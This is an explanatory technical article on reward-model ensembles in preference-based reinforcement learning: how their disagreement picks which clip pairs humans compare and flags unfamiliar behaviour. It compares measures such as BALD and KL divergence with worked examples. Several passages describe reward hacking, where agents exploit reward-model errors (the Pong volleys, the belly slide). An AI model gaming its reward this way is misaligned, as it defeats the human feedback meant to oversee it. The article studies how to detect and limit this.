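# Disagreement among reward models as a guide to what humans should judge next and as a sign of unfamiliar behaviour

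## What does it mean for reward models to disagree?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. In a game, the score can serve as the reward. But nobody has a formula for what people want from a robot that should walk well or scramble an egg, and an agent trained on a rough formula often scores highly while behaving badly. Preference-based reinforcement learning uses human judgments instead. People compare two pieces of behaviour and pick the better one. A neural network called the reward model learns from those choices to give any behaviour a numerical score, and the agent trains on the scores.

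A single reward model outputs a score with no indication of how far to trust it. Comparing several reward models trained for the same task gives some indication, because if they give incompatible verdicts on the same behaviour, at least one of them must be wrong. They can also agree and all be wrong. The group is called an ensemble, each model in it is a member, and disagreement is any measure of how far the members' outputs differ on the same input. Researchers use disagreement to choose which behaviours a human should compare next and to flag behaviour that the members never learned to judge.

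### How a robot learns to walk from comparisons

Picture a simulated robot with a torso and jointed legs, which starts out twitching on the floor. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained robots of this sort with a loop of three processes that run side by side:

1. The robot moves about in the simulator, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy (the rule that turns observations into actions) to raise the total score from the reward model.
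2. Software cuts pairs of short clips, or segments, from the recordings and shows them to a human, who picks the better one, calls a tie, or declines to compare them. Each such request is a query.
3. The reward model updates its weights to fit all the answers collected so far, and the new scores flow back to the robot.

The segments lasted one to two seconds, and the hired raters typically took three to five seconds to answer. With 700 answers per task, the robots did nearly as well on all eight simulated robotics tasks as robots trained by reinforcement learning with the true reward. The same method taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, for which nobody had a reward formula, from 900 queries in under an hour.

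### From a choice between clips to a number

A human's answer concerns two whole segments, while the robot needs a reward at every time step. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for turning pairwise contests into ratings. It works much like the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Write $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$ for the reward model's score when the robot observes $o_t$ and takes action $a_t$. The predicted probability that the human prefers segment $\sigma^1$ to segment $\sigma^2$ is

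$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}.$$

The formula adds up the scores over each segment, exponentiates both totals, and divides the first result by the sum of the two. The probability depends only on the difference between the totals. If one stride totals 6 and another totals 4, the first has an 88% chance of being preferred, while equal totals would give each a 50% chance.

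Training then looks for the scores that make the human's actual answers as probable as possible. It does so by minimising the cross-entropy loss,

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu)} \Big[\mu(1)\log \hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + \mu(2)\log \hat P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1)\Big],$$

where $\mu$ records the answer: $\mu(1)=1$ and $\mu(2)=0$ if the human chose the first segment, one half each for a tie. In the example above, the loss is about 0.13 if the human picks the 6-point stride and about 2.13 if the human picks the other, so a confident wrong prediction costs far more than a confident right one. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%. The basic formula has lasted: *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for language reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, still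 builds on it.

Adding 10 to the reward at every time step raises the totals for two clips of equal length by the same amount, so the predicted preference between them doesn't change. Comparisons therefore don't determine the zero point of the reward, and two members of an ensemble can output quite different raw numbers while agreeing about every pair of clips.

### Why the labels go out of date

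At first the robot only falls over, so the first comparisons are between falls. A reward model can learn from these that falling forward is better than falling backward, but not how a smooth stride differs from a limp, because no clip contains either. The robot then trains to score well on the reward model and soon produces behaviour unlike anything in the labelled set. This is distribution shift, in which a model's inputs stop resembling the ones it was trained on.

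Distribution shift is common in machine learning, but here the reward model helps to cause it. The robot is trained to get high scores, and the training can't distinguish a high score earned by good walking from one caused by an error in the reward model. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their labels at the beginning of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. On the video game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced endless identical volleys. Behaviour that scores high on the reward model but low on the true reward is called reward hacking.

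More labels of the old kind don't necessarily cure this. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, made the point formally for language models, which go through a similar loop with written replies in place of clips. Let $\theta^\circ$ be the reward-model weights that fit human preferences best on the replies of the original policy, and $\theta^*$ the weights that fit best on the replies of the current policy. Then, with both losses measured on the current policy's replies,

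$$\mathcal L^{\text{current}}(\theta^\circ) \ge \mathcal L^{\text{current}}(\theta^*),$$

and the two sides are typically equal only at the first training step. Unlimited labels from the original policy lead to $\theta^\circ$, which is the wrong target. The argument does lean on an assumption, that the network cannot represent the human's true reward exactly. Any fit is then a compromise, and the best compromise depends on where the data lie. That seems a safe thing to assume about people.

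The standard remedy is to keep collecting human preferences throughout training. Christiano and colleagues spread their queries over the whole run, at a rate that halved each time the run doubled in length. *PrefPI* (2026), which presents a method for steering policies towards behaviour outside their original range, takes the same precaution with the competing methods, refitting their reward models on fresh preferences at every iteration. Even so, the reward models always score the robot's current behaviour using labels of its earlier behaviour.

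### Many reward functions fit the same answers

What does a reward model do with behaviour that no label covers? It still outputs a number, and the data don't determine which.

Some of this ambiguity would remain even with unlimited data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much. If the answers follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and cover every possible pair of clips, of every length, they determine the reward for every transition that can occur. Answers from a human who never makes a mistake can reveal less, because how often a rater picks one clip over another carries information about how much better it is, while an infallible rater shows only which is better. Order alone isn't enough when outcomes depend on chance. For example, whether the robot should risk a leap depends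 on how bad the fall would be. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) contains small worked cases in which two reward functions give identical preferences over clips but different best actions.

In practice, the shortage of labels is a much bigger problem. A comparison with two possible answers gives at most one bit of information, so 700 comparisons give at most 700 bits about a function defined over every posture and movement the robot could make. As a result, many settings of a network's weights usually make similar predictions on the training comparisons but may differ on novel inputs, as *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) describes.

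Suppose that in every labelled clip the robot either stumbles forward with its torso raised or lies still. One reward model could fit the labels by scoring forward speed, and another could fit them equally well by scoring torso height. If the robot then learns to slide quickly on its belly, the speed-based model will give the slide a high score and the height-based model will give it a low one. This disagreement is a sign that the labels didn't establish whether to reward speed or height.

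An ensemble is an easy way to get a few such alternatives. Its members start from different random weights or are trained on different resamplings of the labels, so they end up at different solutions. Christiano and colleagues used three members. That is a tiny sample from an enormous set of solutions, though, and if all three reward speed, they will all make the same error and score the belly slide highly.

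Disagreement among reward models is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, rather than aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome itself. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) compare asking whether a coin will land heads or tails with asking whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone might put 50% on each answer in both cases, but a dictionary would settle the second question, while nothing can settle the first before the toss.

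For the walking robot, uncertainty about the belly slide is epistemic, because a few labels would settle whether raters prefer it to an upright walk. Uncertainty is aleatoric when two gaits are so closely matched that raters split evenly, and even a thousand more labels would only confirm the split. An ensemble's average prediction can be 50% in both cases, but the spread of its members' predictions can distinguish them. Well-fitted members all predict about 50% for the matched gaits, while for the slide against an upright walk, one member might predict 95% and another 5%.

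The boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on the set-up. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that an extra input feature can remove uncertainty that looked irreducible. Likewise, a longer clip might reveal a limp in one of the two gaits, and the raters would then agree.

### From committees to deep reward models

The idea of asking where models disagree is older than deep learning. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) studied a learner that can choose its own questions, and illustrated the method with the game of high-low. A teacher holds a hidden number between 0 and 1, and the learner names numbers and hears whether each is too high or too low. The answers so far leave an interval of candidates, called the version space. A random question falls inside that interval with a probability equal to its width, so as the interval shrinks, almost every random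 question is wasted. The committee method draws an even number of candidates at random from the interval and asks about a point that half of them lie above and half below. With a large committee, each question effectively halves the interval, which gains one full bit of information. The error falls exponentially with the number of questions, whereas with random questions it falls roughly as one over that number. *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1992) then proved that the error also falls exponentially with a committee of only two, provided that the information gained per question stays above some positive floor.

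These results assume that the teacher never errs, that some student can match the teacher perfectly, and that the committee is a fair random sample of all the students consistent with the teacher's answers. These assumptions don't hold when a human judges robots. Committees of deep reward models use the same method, but the results don't guarantee that it works for them.

The move from classifying inputs to comparing behaviour came in 2012 with *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli. They sampled two policies that fitted the human's answers so far, ran both from the same starting state, and asked the human which trajectory they preferred if the two differed enough. They noted that visibly different clips are also easier to judge.

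Two years later Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014), in *Active Reward Learning*, put a learned reward on a real robot hand that was learning to grasp a box. They used numerical ratings in place of comparisons, and a single Gaussian process in place of an ensemble. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that supplies a variance with every prediction, and with the kind they chose, the variance grows as an input gets further from the rated examples. The robot asked for a rating only when

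$$\frac{\sigma(o)}{\sqrt{\beta}} > \lambda,$$

where $\sigma(o)$ is the standard deviation of the predicted reward for outcome $o$, $\beta$ is the estimated variance of the noise in the human's ratings, and $\lambda$ is a threshold, set to 3 on the real hand. The ratio weighs epistemic uncertainty against aleatoric. Two of the three trials needed 6 and 12 ratings. During the third, a thumb joint failed, the old grasp stopped working, and the robot began to try grasps it had never attempted. Queries shot up, to 27 in all, and the robot found a new way to hold the box.

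Christiano and colleagues brought the approach to deep networks in 2017, using the spread of predictions across three ensemble members to choose which pairs to show human judges. It remains in use. *AERO* (2026), a method for language models under a limited labelling budget, uses the split in an ensemble's votes to decide when to request feedback, and *UBP2* (2026) uses ensembles of reward models to steer a simulated agent's exploration.

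### Two uses, and why they can come apart

The rise in variance after the thumb broke showed the experimenters which grasps needed a rating (query selection), and it coincided with the robot entering unfamiliar territory (novelty detection). But a signal that is good for one use isn't necessarily good for the other. The formula for a Gaussian process of the kind that Daniel and colleagues used ties variance to distance from the training data. An ensemble of neural networks has no such link built in, though *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), on language models, and many other projects treat ensemble disagreement as a stand-in for unfamiliar inputs.

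The two uses also differ in what they require. Query selection means ranking the available candidate pairs by how much they merit a human's time. A poor choice wastes one label, and the next round offers another chance. Novelty detection needs a threshold of disagreement above which people should stop trusting the score, and that threshold must hold on behaviour that the agent found by searching for high scores. Christiano and colleagues obtained feedback on less than 1% of their agents' interactions. A novelty detector would have to cover the rest, and a single wrong score that it fails to flag can be enough for the agent to train on.

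*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives theoretical support for this worry. It constructs a case in which all the training data come from one region and carry no information about another. In the robot example, every labelled clip would show walking, and those labels would carry no information about whether the rater likes hopping. No number of walking clips would reduce the uncertainty about hopping, but one noiseless label on a hop would remove it. Young then proves that ensemble disagreement need not reflect this uncertainty. In one idealised training regime, the disagreement shrinks to zero while the uncertainty does not change. In another, closer to an ordinary ensemble trained once on a fixed dataset, the disagreement is randomness left over from the members' starting weights, multiplied by a scale that the experimenter picks. Changing that scale would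 raise or lower the disagreement on every input together, which could leave a ranking of candidate queries intact but would invalidate a fixed alarm threshold.

Conversely, a detector that reliably picks out novel behaviour may be a bad guide to what humans should judge. A robot can fall over in many new ways, and learning to rank them does little to help it walk. Wilson and colleagues encountered a similar problem with a simulated bicycle, and they suggest drawing the starting states for queries from a distribution that excludes states in which the bicycle has already crashed.

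## How is disagreement calculated?

Two programs can both choose queries "by disagreement" from the same ensemble and still choose different ones, because half a dozen formulas go by that name. Some take only each member's verdict on a pair of clips, others take a probability, and others take raw scores. Three invented pairs show how much this matters. An ensemble has three members, and each uses the Bradley-Terry formula to give the probability that the human will prefer the first clip:

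- **Pair A:** 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1
- **Pair B:** 0.55, 0.45 and 0.55
- **Pair C:** 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5

Pair A is the one to show a human. One member gives the first clip a very high probability of being preferred and another gives the second clip a very high probability, so whichever clip the human chooses, one member's prediction will be badly wrong. All three members give probabilities close to 50% on pair B and exactly 50% on pair C.

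### Votes and probabilities

The crudest measure reduces each member to a vote for whichever clip it scores higher. If a fraction $p$ of the members vote for the first clip, the disagreement is the variance of the votes,

$$p(1-p),$$

which is zero for a unanimous vote and reaches its maximum of 0.25 for an even split. On pair A two members out of three favour the first clip, so the result is $\tfrac23 \times \tfrac13 = 0.222$. Pair B also splits two to one and also gets 0.222. The formula discards how confident each member was, which is the only thing that separates the two pairs.

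With three members, the vote variance can take only two values, 0 and 0.222. A program that ranks a thousand candidate pairs by vote variance therefore sorts them into just two groups, and its choice within the higher-variance group is arbitrary. The scores of nearly tied pairs are also unstable. Pair C scores 0 if ties count as votes for the second clip, but changing one member's output from 0.500 to 0.501 would raise its score to 0.222, the same as pair A's.

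The obvious improvement is to keep the probabilities. Write $p_i$ for member $i$'s probability, $m$ for the number of members and $\bar p$ for their average. The variance of the preference probabilities is

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m (p_i-\bar p)^2 .$$

This measure is large when members confidently make opposite predictions. It is 0.109 for pair A, 0.0022 for pair B and zero for pair C. The values for A and B differ 49-fold, although the two pairs have the same vote count.

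Christiano and colleagues chose the pairs for which the members' predictions had the highest variance, and both measures are interpretations of that rule. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) treats the predictions as votes and computes $p(1-p)$. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based reinforcement learning, uses the variance of the probabilities. So two experiments that report results for "ensemble disagreement" may have used different measures. With an ensemble of three, the probabilities look like the better choice, because the members have already computed them and using them breaks nearly all the ties.

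### Why not ask about the least certain pair?

A simpler idea is to average the members' predictions, or train only one model, and query the pair whose outcome is hardest to predict. The usual measure of unpredictability is entropy,

$$H(\bar p) = -\bar p\ln \bar p-(1-\bar p)\ln(1-\bar p),$$

which peaks at $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ when $\bar p$ is 50%. The unit is the nat, and 0.693 nats make one bit. Entropy doesn't need an ensemble at all, and Lee and colleagues computed it from a single preference predictor.

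The entropies for the three pairs are 0.6909, 0.6926 and 0.6931. They are almost equal, and the small differences rank the pairs in the wrong order. C has the highest entropy, although the ensemble members agree perfectly on it, and A has the lowest.

The trouble is that the average lumps epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty together. For a yes-or-no answer, the total variance splits exactly into those two parts, a decomposition that *RewardUQ* sets out for language reward models:

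$$\bar p(1-\bar p) \;=\; \underbrace{\frac1m\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2}_{\text{epistemic}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac1m\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{aleatoric}} .$$

For pair A this reads 0.249 = 0.109 + 0.140. For pair B it is 0.2497 = 0.0022 + 0.2475, and for pair C it is 0.25 = 0 + 0.25. The totals hardly differ, while the epistemic part is nearly half of the total for A, under 1% for B and nothing for C. The probability variance is therefore the total uncertainty with the members' own estimate of human noise taken out. (The members may of course be wrong about the noise.)

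### Mutual information

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, did the same subtraction with entropies. They looked for the query whose answer is expected to narrow down the plausible settings of the model's weights the most. Calculating this directly is infeasible for a neural network, because it requires measuring the entropy of a distribution over a huge number of weights and refitting the model for each possible answer to each candidate pair, or two thousand times for a thousand pairs.

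The way round this is that mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another, is symmetric. The information that the answer would give about the weights equals the information that the weights would give about the answer, and the members' existing predictions are enough to estimate the second. With the members standing in for the plausible weight settings $\theta$, and $y$ for the human's answer,

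$$I(y;\theta) = H(\bar p)-\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m H(p_i).$$

The first term is high when the ensemble's combined prediction is uncertain, and the second is low when each member's own prediction is confident. A pair scores high only if both are true. On pair A the members' own entropies are 0.325, 0.673 and 0.325, which average 0.441, so the mutual information is 0.691 − 0.441 = 0.250 nats. Pair B gets 0.0045 and pair C gets zero. Houlsby and colleagues named the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, usually shortened to BALD.

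Houlsby and colleagues also tested alternatives to mutual information. On an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points on the boundary between two classes, a learner that queried by plain entropy did badly because it made no allowance for the noise. Committees that chose queries by counting votes also did badly, because a vote doesn't record whether the member was unsure. On many real datasets, though, plain entropy did as well as mutual information, which they took as a sign that those datasets contained little noise. If each member is certain of its answer, the second term of mutual information is zero and the two measures are equal. People who compare two similar gaits are not so consistent, so the choice of measure should matter more for human preferences than it did on those datasets.

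Probability variance and mutual information usually rank pairs similarly, but they differ when the models are nearly certain. Suppose three models give one pair probabilities of 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45, and another pair 0.99, 0.94 and 0.89. The variance is 0.0017 for both pairs, but the mutual information is 0.0033 nats for the first and 0.0171 for the second, about five times as much. For the second pair, the model at 0.99 gives the less likely answer a 1% chance and the model at 0.89 gives it an 11% chance, so getting that answer would be strong evidence about which model to believe. Whether the higher score is an advantage depends on how often such surprising answers are mistakes by the rater.

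Mutual information measures what the answer reveals about all the model's weights, including those that don't matter. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) points out that BALD ignores which inputs the model will later have to judge. For example, comparing two bizarre falls may reveal a lot about weights that affect only the scoring of bizarre falls, but those weights will rarely matter once the robot has learned to walk. The vote and probability variances also ignore the robot's future behaviour.

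### Divergence from the average

Another family of measures asks how far each member's prediction lies from the ensemble's average prediction. The usual yardstick is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they separate. Averaged over the members, it is

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\sum_y p_i(y)\ln\frac{p_i(y)}{\bar p(y)},$$

where $y$ runs over the possible answers. On pair A the three members contribute 0.317, 0.009 and 0.424, and the average is 0.250.

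The average KL divergence always equals the mutual information. Splitting the logarithm in the KL formula gives two terms. The first is minus the members' average entropy, and the second is $H(\bar p)$, because averaging $p_i(y)$ over the members gives $\bar p(y)$. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) derives the same quantity as the information gained from a query, for a robot arm with three reward models. It measures the quantity in bits, so pair A would score 0.36.

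Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, used the KL form in ReQueST, a method that generates behaviour for a human to label. They noted that they had not compared it with mutual information, but the two would have been equal for any one label. Their measure was distinctive because it worked on single transitions (a state, an action and the next state), which users labelled as good, neutral or unsafe. Reddy and colleagues computed the divergence at each transition and averaged it along the trajectory.

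The Jensen-Rényi divergence keeps the subtraction and swaps the entropy. Rényi's entropy has an adjustable order $\alpha$, and the divergence is

$$H_\alpha(\bar p)-\frac1m\sum_i H_\alpha(p_i),\qquad H_\alpha(p)=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\ln\sum_y p(y)^\alpha .$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this divergence turns into mutual information. At order 2 it gives 0.338 for pair A, 0.0088 for pair B and zero for pair C, so the ranking stays the same. The order-2 version is easier to compute when each member outputs a bell curve over possible rewards instead of a single number, because the average of several bell curves has a neat formula for its order-2 entropy but not for its ordinary entropy. *UBP2* uses the divergence for its reward models because it separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. That is a good reason to prefer it to plain entropy, but not to mutual information, which also separates the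 two.

The measures so far compare as follows:

| Measure | Pair A | Pair B | Pair C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of votes | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0 |
| Variance of probabilities | 0.109 | 0.0022 | 0 |
| Mutual information (= average KL), nats | 0.250 | 0.0045 | 0 |
| Jensen-Rényi divergence, order 2 | 0.338 | 0.0088 | 0 |
| Entropy of the averaged prediction, nats | 0.6909 | 0.6926 | 0.6931 |

### A pair is not a state

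Apart from the KL divergence in ReQueST and the Jensen-Rényi divergence in UBP2, which apply to single moments of behaviour, everything above concerns a pair of clips. But a robot in training collects a reward at each time step, with no second clip to compare. The common measure for a single input $s$ is the standard deviation of the members' scalar rewards,

$$u(s)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^m\big(\hat r_i(s)-\bar r(s)\big)^2},$$

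where $\hat r_i(s)$ is member $i$'s reward and $\bar r(s)$ is the average. The same formula works for a clip's total. It is large when members put very different values on one piece of behaviour. Under the Bradley-Terry model the human's noise enters only when the human picks a clip, and the reward itself is a fixed number. *RewardUQ* therefore treats the whole of this spread as epistemic.

Disagreement about each of two clips doesn't add up to disagreement about the pair. Suppose that the members all give a familiar walk a total of 0 but differ on how bad it is to fall. They score one fall at −1, −5 and −9, and a slightly clumsier fall at −1.2, −5.2 and −9.2. The standard deviation is 4 for each fall, which is enormous. Yet all three members put the first fall 0.2 ahead, so all three predict that the human will prefer it with a probability of 55%. The disagreement about the pair is zero.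 Houlsby and colleagues derived the general rule for Gaussian processes, and it holds for any ensemble:

$$\mathrm{Var}[R(\sigma^1)-R(\sigma^2)]=\mathrm{Var}[R(\sigma^1)]+\mathrm{Var}[R(\sigma^2)]-2\,\mathrm{Cov}[R(\sigma^1),R(\sigma^2)],$$

where $R(\sigma)$ is the total reward for a clip. The covariance is high for the two falls because a member that is harsh on one is harsh on the other, and it cancels the rest.

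Reward models can also disagree only mildly about each clip but strongly about which one is better, which makes the pair an excellent query. Suppose a speed-based model gives the belly slide 3 and the upright walk 1, while a height-based model gives them 1 and 3. The variance is 2 for each clip and the covariance is −2, so the variance of the difference is 8. The speed-based model predicts an 88% chance that the human will prefer the slide, and the height-based model predicts 12%.

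Query selection should therefore measure disagreement over pairs of clips, because the human's answer gives information only about the difference between the two. Comparing the two falls would not help the ensemble learn how bad falling is. A novelty flag should measure disagreement over single states, because it has to flag the falls whatever clip they are paired with, and because disagreement over a pair doesn't show which clip is unfamiliar.

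Disagreement about rewards can also shrink when the rewards are converted into preference probabilities. When a fall is compared with the walk, the members' reward gaps of 1, 5 and 9 become probabilities of 73%, 99.3% and 99.99% that the human prefers the walk. The last two members are 4 points apart on the fall but make almost the same prediction, because the Bradley-Terry curve flattens out. This is appropriate for choosing a query, since the human's answer is hardly in doubt, but it removes most of the signal for an alarm.

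Combining single-clip uncertainties afterwards doesn't recover the pair measure either. *RewardUQ* builds a range for each reply's reward (the mean plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation), then gets bounds on the preference by comparing the top of one range with the bottom of the other. With a multiple of 1, the bounds for the two falls would be 0.04% and 99.97%, even though every member predicts 55%. Such bounds are safe but can be too wide to be useful, because they leave out the covariance between the two rewards.

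### Scores without a common zero

The example of the falls assumed that all members give the familiar walk a total of 0. The training data doesn't ensure this, because comparisons don't fix the zero point. One member might give two strides totals of 6 and 4, another 16 and 14, and another −4 and −6. All three predict the same 88% preference for the first stride, yet the standard deviation of their totals for each stride is 10.

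Each reward model in the ensemble may add a different constant to its score for every state. This doesn't affect disagreement measured on pairs of clips of equal length, the only kind Lee and colleagues compared, because subtracting one clip's total from the other's cancels the constant. It does affect disagreement measured on a single state. A novelty flag based on raw scores could therefore show large disagreement about a stride the ensemble has scored many times, only because training left its members with different constants.

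One repair is to normalise each member before comparing them. Run all the members on the same batch of behaviour, record each one's mean reward $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $s_i$, and replace its output with

$$z_i(s)=\frac{\hat r_i(s)-\mu_i}{s_i}.$$

Christiano and colleagues normalised each member's scores independently before averaging them into the reward used to train the robot. Normalising also makes the spread meaningful. In the example, all three members then score the strides +1 and −1, so the false disagreement disappears.

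Dividing by $s_i$ is more debatable than subtracting $\mu_i$, because the scale of the rewards affects the predictions and the zero point does not. Doubling every reward, for example, turns an 88% preference into 98%. Normalisation removes such differences in confidence between members. This matters little if the human answers contain no contradictions, because training can then keep lowering the loss by increasing the rewards, and the final scale mostly reflects when training stopped and how strongly it penalised large weights. If the raters are inconsistent, however, the scale carries information about how often they choose the worse clip.

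The other repair acts during training. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, a study of reward-model ensembles for language models, added a penalty on the sum of the two rewards in each pair. Written for clips, the training objective becomes

$$\text{loss}(\hat r_i)+\eta\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2)}\big(R_i(\sigma^1)+R_i(\sigma^2)\big)^2,$$

with $\eta$ a small positive number. The member that scored the strides 6 and 4 has a sum of 10 and pays a penalty proportional to 100. Shifting both scores down by 5 gives +1 and −1, which removes the penalty and leaves the gap of 2 intact. The other members end up at the same place.

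This correction matters more for language models than for robots. Raters compare two replies to the same prompt, so the undetermined constant can differ for every prompt, and subtracting one overall mean from each member's scores can't correct for it. Eisenstein and colleagues warned that without a correction, taking the median or the minimum of the members' scores is meaningless. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty and calls it often overlooked but crucial, because stray constants inflate the standard deviation.

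The penalty distorts the rewards when all pairs share one constant, as in robot control. A pair of two good strides should have a high sum of rewards and a pair of two falls a low one, but the penalty pulls both sums towards zero. This shrinks the difference in reward between good and bad behaviour, which is a reason to keep $\eta$ small.

Asking people to rate single items instead of comparing them avoids the problem, because the ratings set the zero point of the reward scale. Eisenstein and colleagues note that reward models trained on such ratings need no adjustment before they are combined. The same is true of models trained on the good, neutral and unsafe labels that Reddy and colleagues collected.

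Limiting the size of the outputs caps how far apart two members' zeros can drift, but it doesn't align them. Lee and colleagues and Mehta and Losey both did this by passing the reward through a tanh function, which keeps it between −1 and +1. The limit could also hide real disagreement. If unfamiliar behaviour drives every member's output close to +1, the standard deviation falls to almost nothing, however different the scores were before the tanh was applied.

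## How does disagreement choose the next comparison?

Once every pair of clips has a disagreement score, a program can rank the pairs, show the top ones to a human, retrain the reward models on the answers and repeat the process. Christiano and colleagues set this pattern in 2017, and later work follows much of it. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024), for example, draws clips at random from stored experience and keeps the pairs with the largest variance across its reward models.

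### One round of selection

The 2017 system ran its three processes side by side, but the method is easier to follow as a single round:

1. Give each of the three members its own training set, by drawing answers at random from the database, with replacement, until the set is as large as the database.
2. Train each member on its own set.
3. Cut clips from the robot's recordings and pair them at random, making ten times as many pairs as the human will see.
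4. Have each member predict the human's choice for every pair, and compute the variance of the three predictions.
5. Show the human the tenth of the pairs with the highest variance.
6. Add the answers to the database and return to step 1.

Because step 1 samples with replacement, some answers appear several times in a member's training set and others don't appear at all. On average, a member misses about 37% (1/e) of the answers. Christiano and colleagues held out the same fraction to check each member for overfitting. Members miss different answers, which helps make their predictions differ.

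Suppose that a robot can walk a little and has begun to slide on its belly, and that the human has time for two comparisons. The program scores 20 pairs. Five of them might look like this, with each member giving the probability that the human prefers the first clip:

| Pair | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belly slide or upright walk | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.144 |
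| Another belly slide or upright walk | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.131 |
| Crawl or hop | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.047 |
| Two similar strides | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.0002 |
| Upright walk or fall | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.0001 |

If the other 15 pairs all score lower, the human sees the two slides. If the human prefers the walk both times, the retrained models might predict 0.08, 0.05 and 0.10 for the first pair. The variance drops to 0.0004, and the crawl and the hop move to the top of the list.

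Resampling can delay this. Each member has a 37% chance of missing any particular answer, so there is about a 75% chance that at least one of the three trains without it. A question the human has answered only once can therefore stay near the top of the ranking.

The questions also become less frequent as training goes on. On the robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained robot at the start, which is 175 out of 700. After $T$ frames of training, the labelling rate was proportional to

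$$\frac{2\times10^6}{T+2\times10^6},$$

so it fell to half its initial value by 2 million frames and to a tenth by 18 million. In a run of 20 million frames, half of the remaining 525 comparisons would arrive within the first 4.6 million. Christiano and colleagues wanted a good reward model early on, while keeping some labels for behaviour that appears later. The exact schedule may not matter much. Lee and colleagues compared falling, constant and rising rates with the same total number of queries, and found no big differences in most of their environments.

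### Where the candidates come from

The next comparison can only come from the pairs that were ranked. Christiano and colleagues cut their candidate pairs from the trajectories the robot was producing as it trained. Lee and colleagues instead stored all of the robot's experience in a buffer and drew candidates from the whole buffer.

A buffer of this kind fills up with behaviour the robot no longer produces. If it holds a million steps and only the latest 50,000 resemble what the robot does now, a random pair has a 90% chance of containing no current behaviour. Ranking by disagreement may not correct this, because the reward models may disagree most about an unusual fall from the first hour. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) therefore draws its queries from a separate buffer of recent trajectories, a change that takes about 20 lines of code. *A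 Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also prefers current behaviour, for the same reason that a query is wasted if it improves the reward model only in situations the policy may never visit.

If the human saw only recent behaviour, though, they would be comparing one stride with another almost identical stride. Including some older behaviour provides contrast. In *Learning Real-World Acrobatic Flight from Human Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues taught drones to fly loops. They chose a third of the pairs of clips at random and a third by the disagreement among five reward models. For the remaining third, they matched a clip from the latest stage of training with an earlier one, so the human could judge directly whether the drone had improved.

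A method can also search every pair and change the score instead. *UBP2* ranks pairs across the whole buffer because a small random batch can miss the most informative comparison. Its score combines uncertainty with the predicted preference, which favours promising behaviour. DUO, a 2025 method described in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), selects pairs that are informative, diverse and close to the current policy.

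Shin and colleagues took candidates from a fixed dataset recorded earlier, often for another purpose. The robot doesn't have to act while the reward model learns, so this approach is attractive when trial and error is dangerous. The search can also run for as long as time allows and return the best pair found so far. The dataset needn't contain the behaviour the human wants. Shin and colleagues trained a simulated robot to circle a maze anticlockwise, using recordings of it moving between random points and a human's comparisons of short clips. None of the recordings showed a full circuit.

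The pool of pairs has to be big enough. In a pilot study by Shin and colleagues, six people each labelled 100 random pairs, and the program then chose from those. Combining the six sets gave better results than most individuals' sets, and the researchers suspected that 100 pairs had been too few to choose from.

### The top of the list, or everything above a threshold?

Taking the top tenth of pairs by disagreement sends that tenth to the human in every round, even when the members agree about nearly everything. A threshold avoids this by sending only the pairs on which disagreement exceeds a set level. Daniel and colleagues used a threshold in this way for their robot hand, with ratings instead of pairs.

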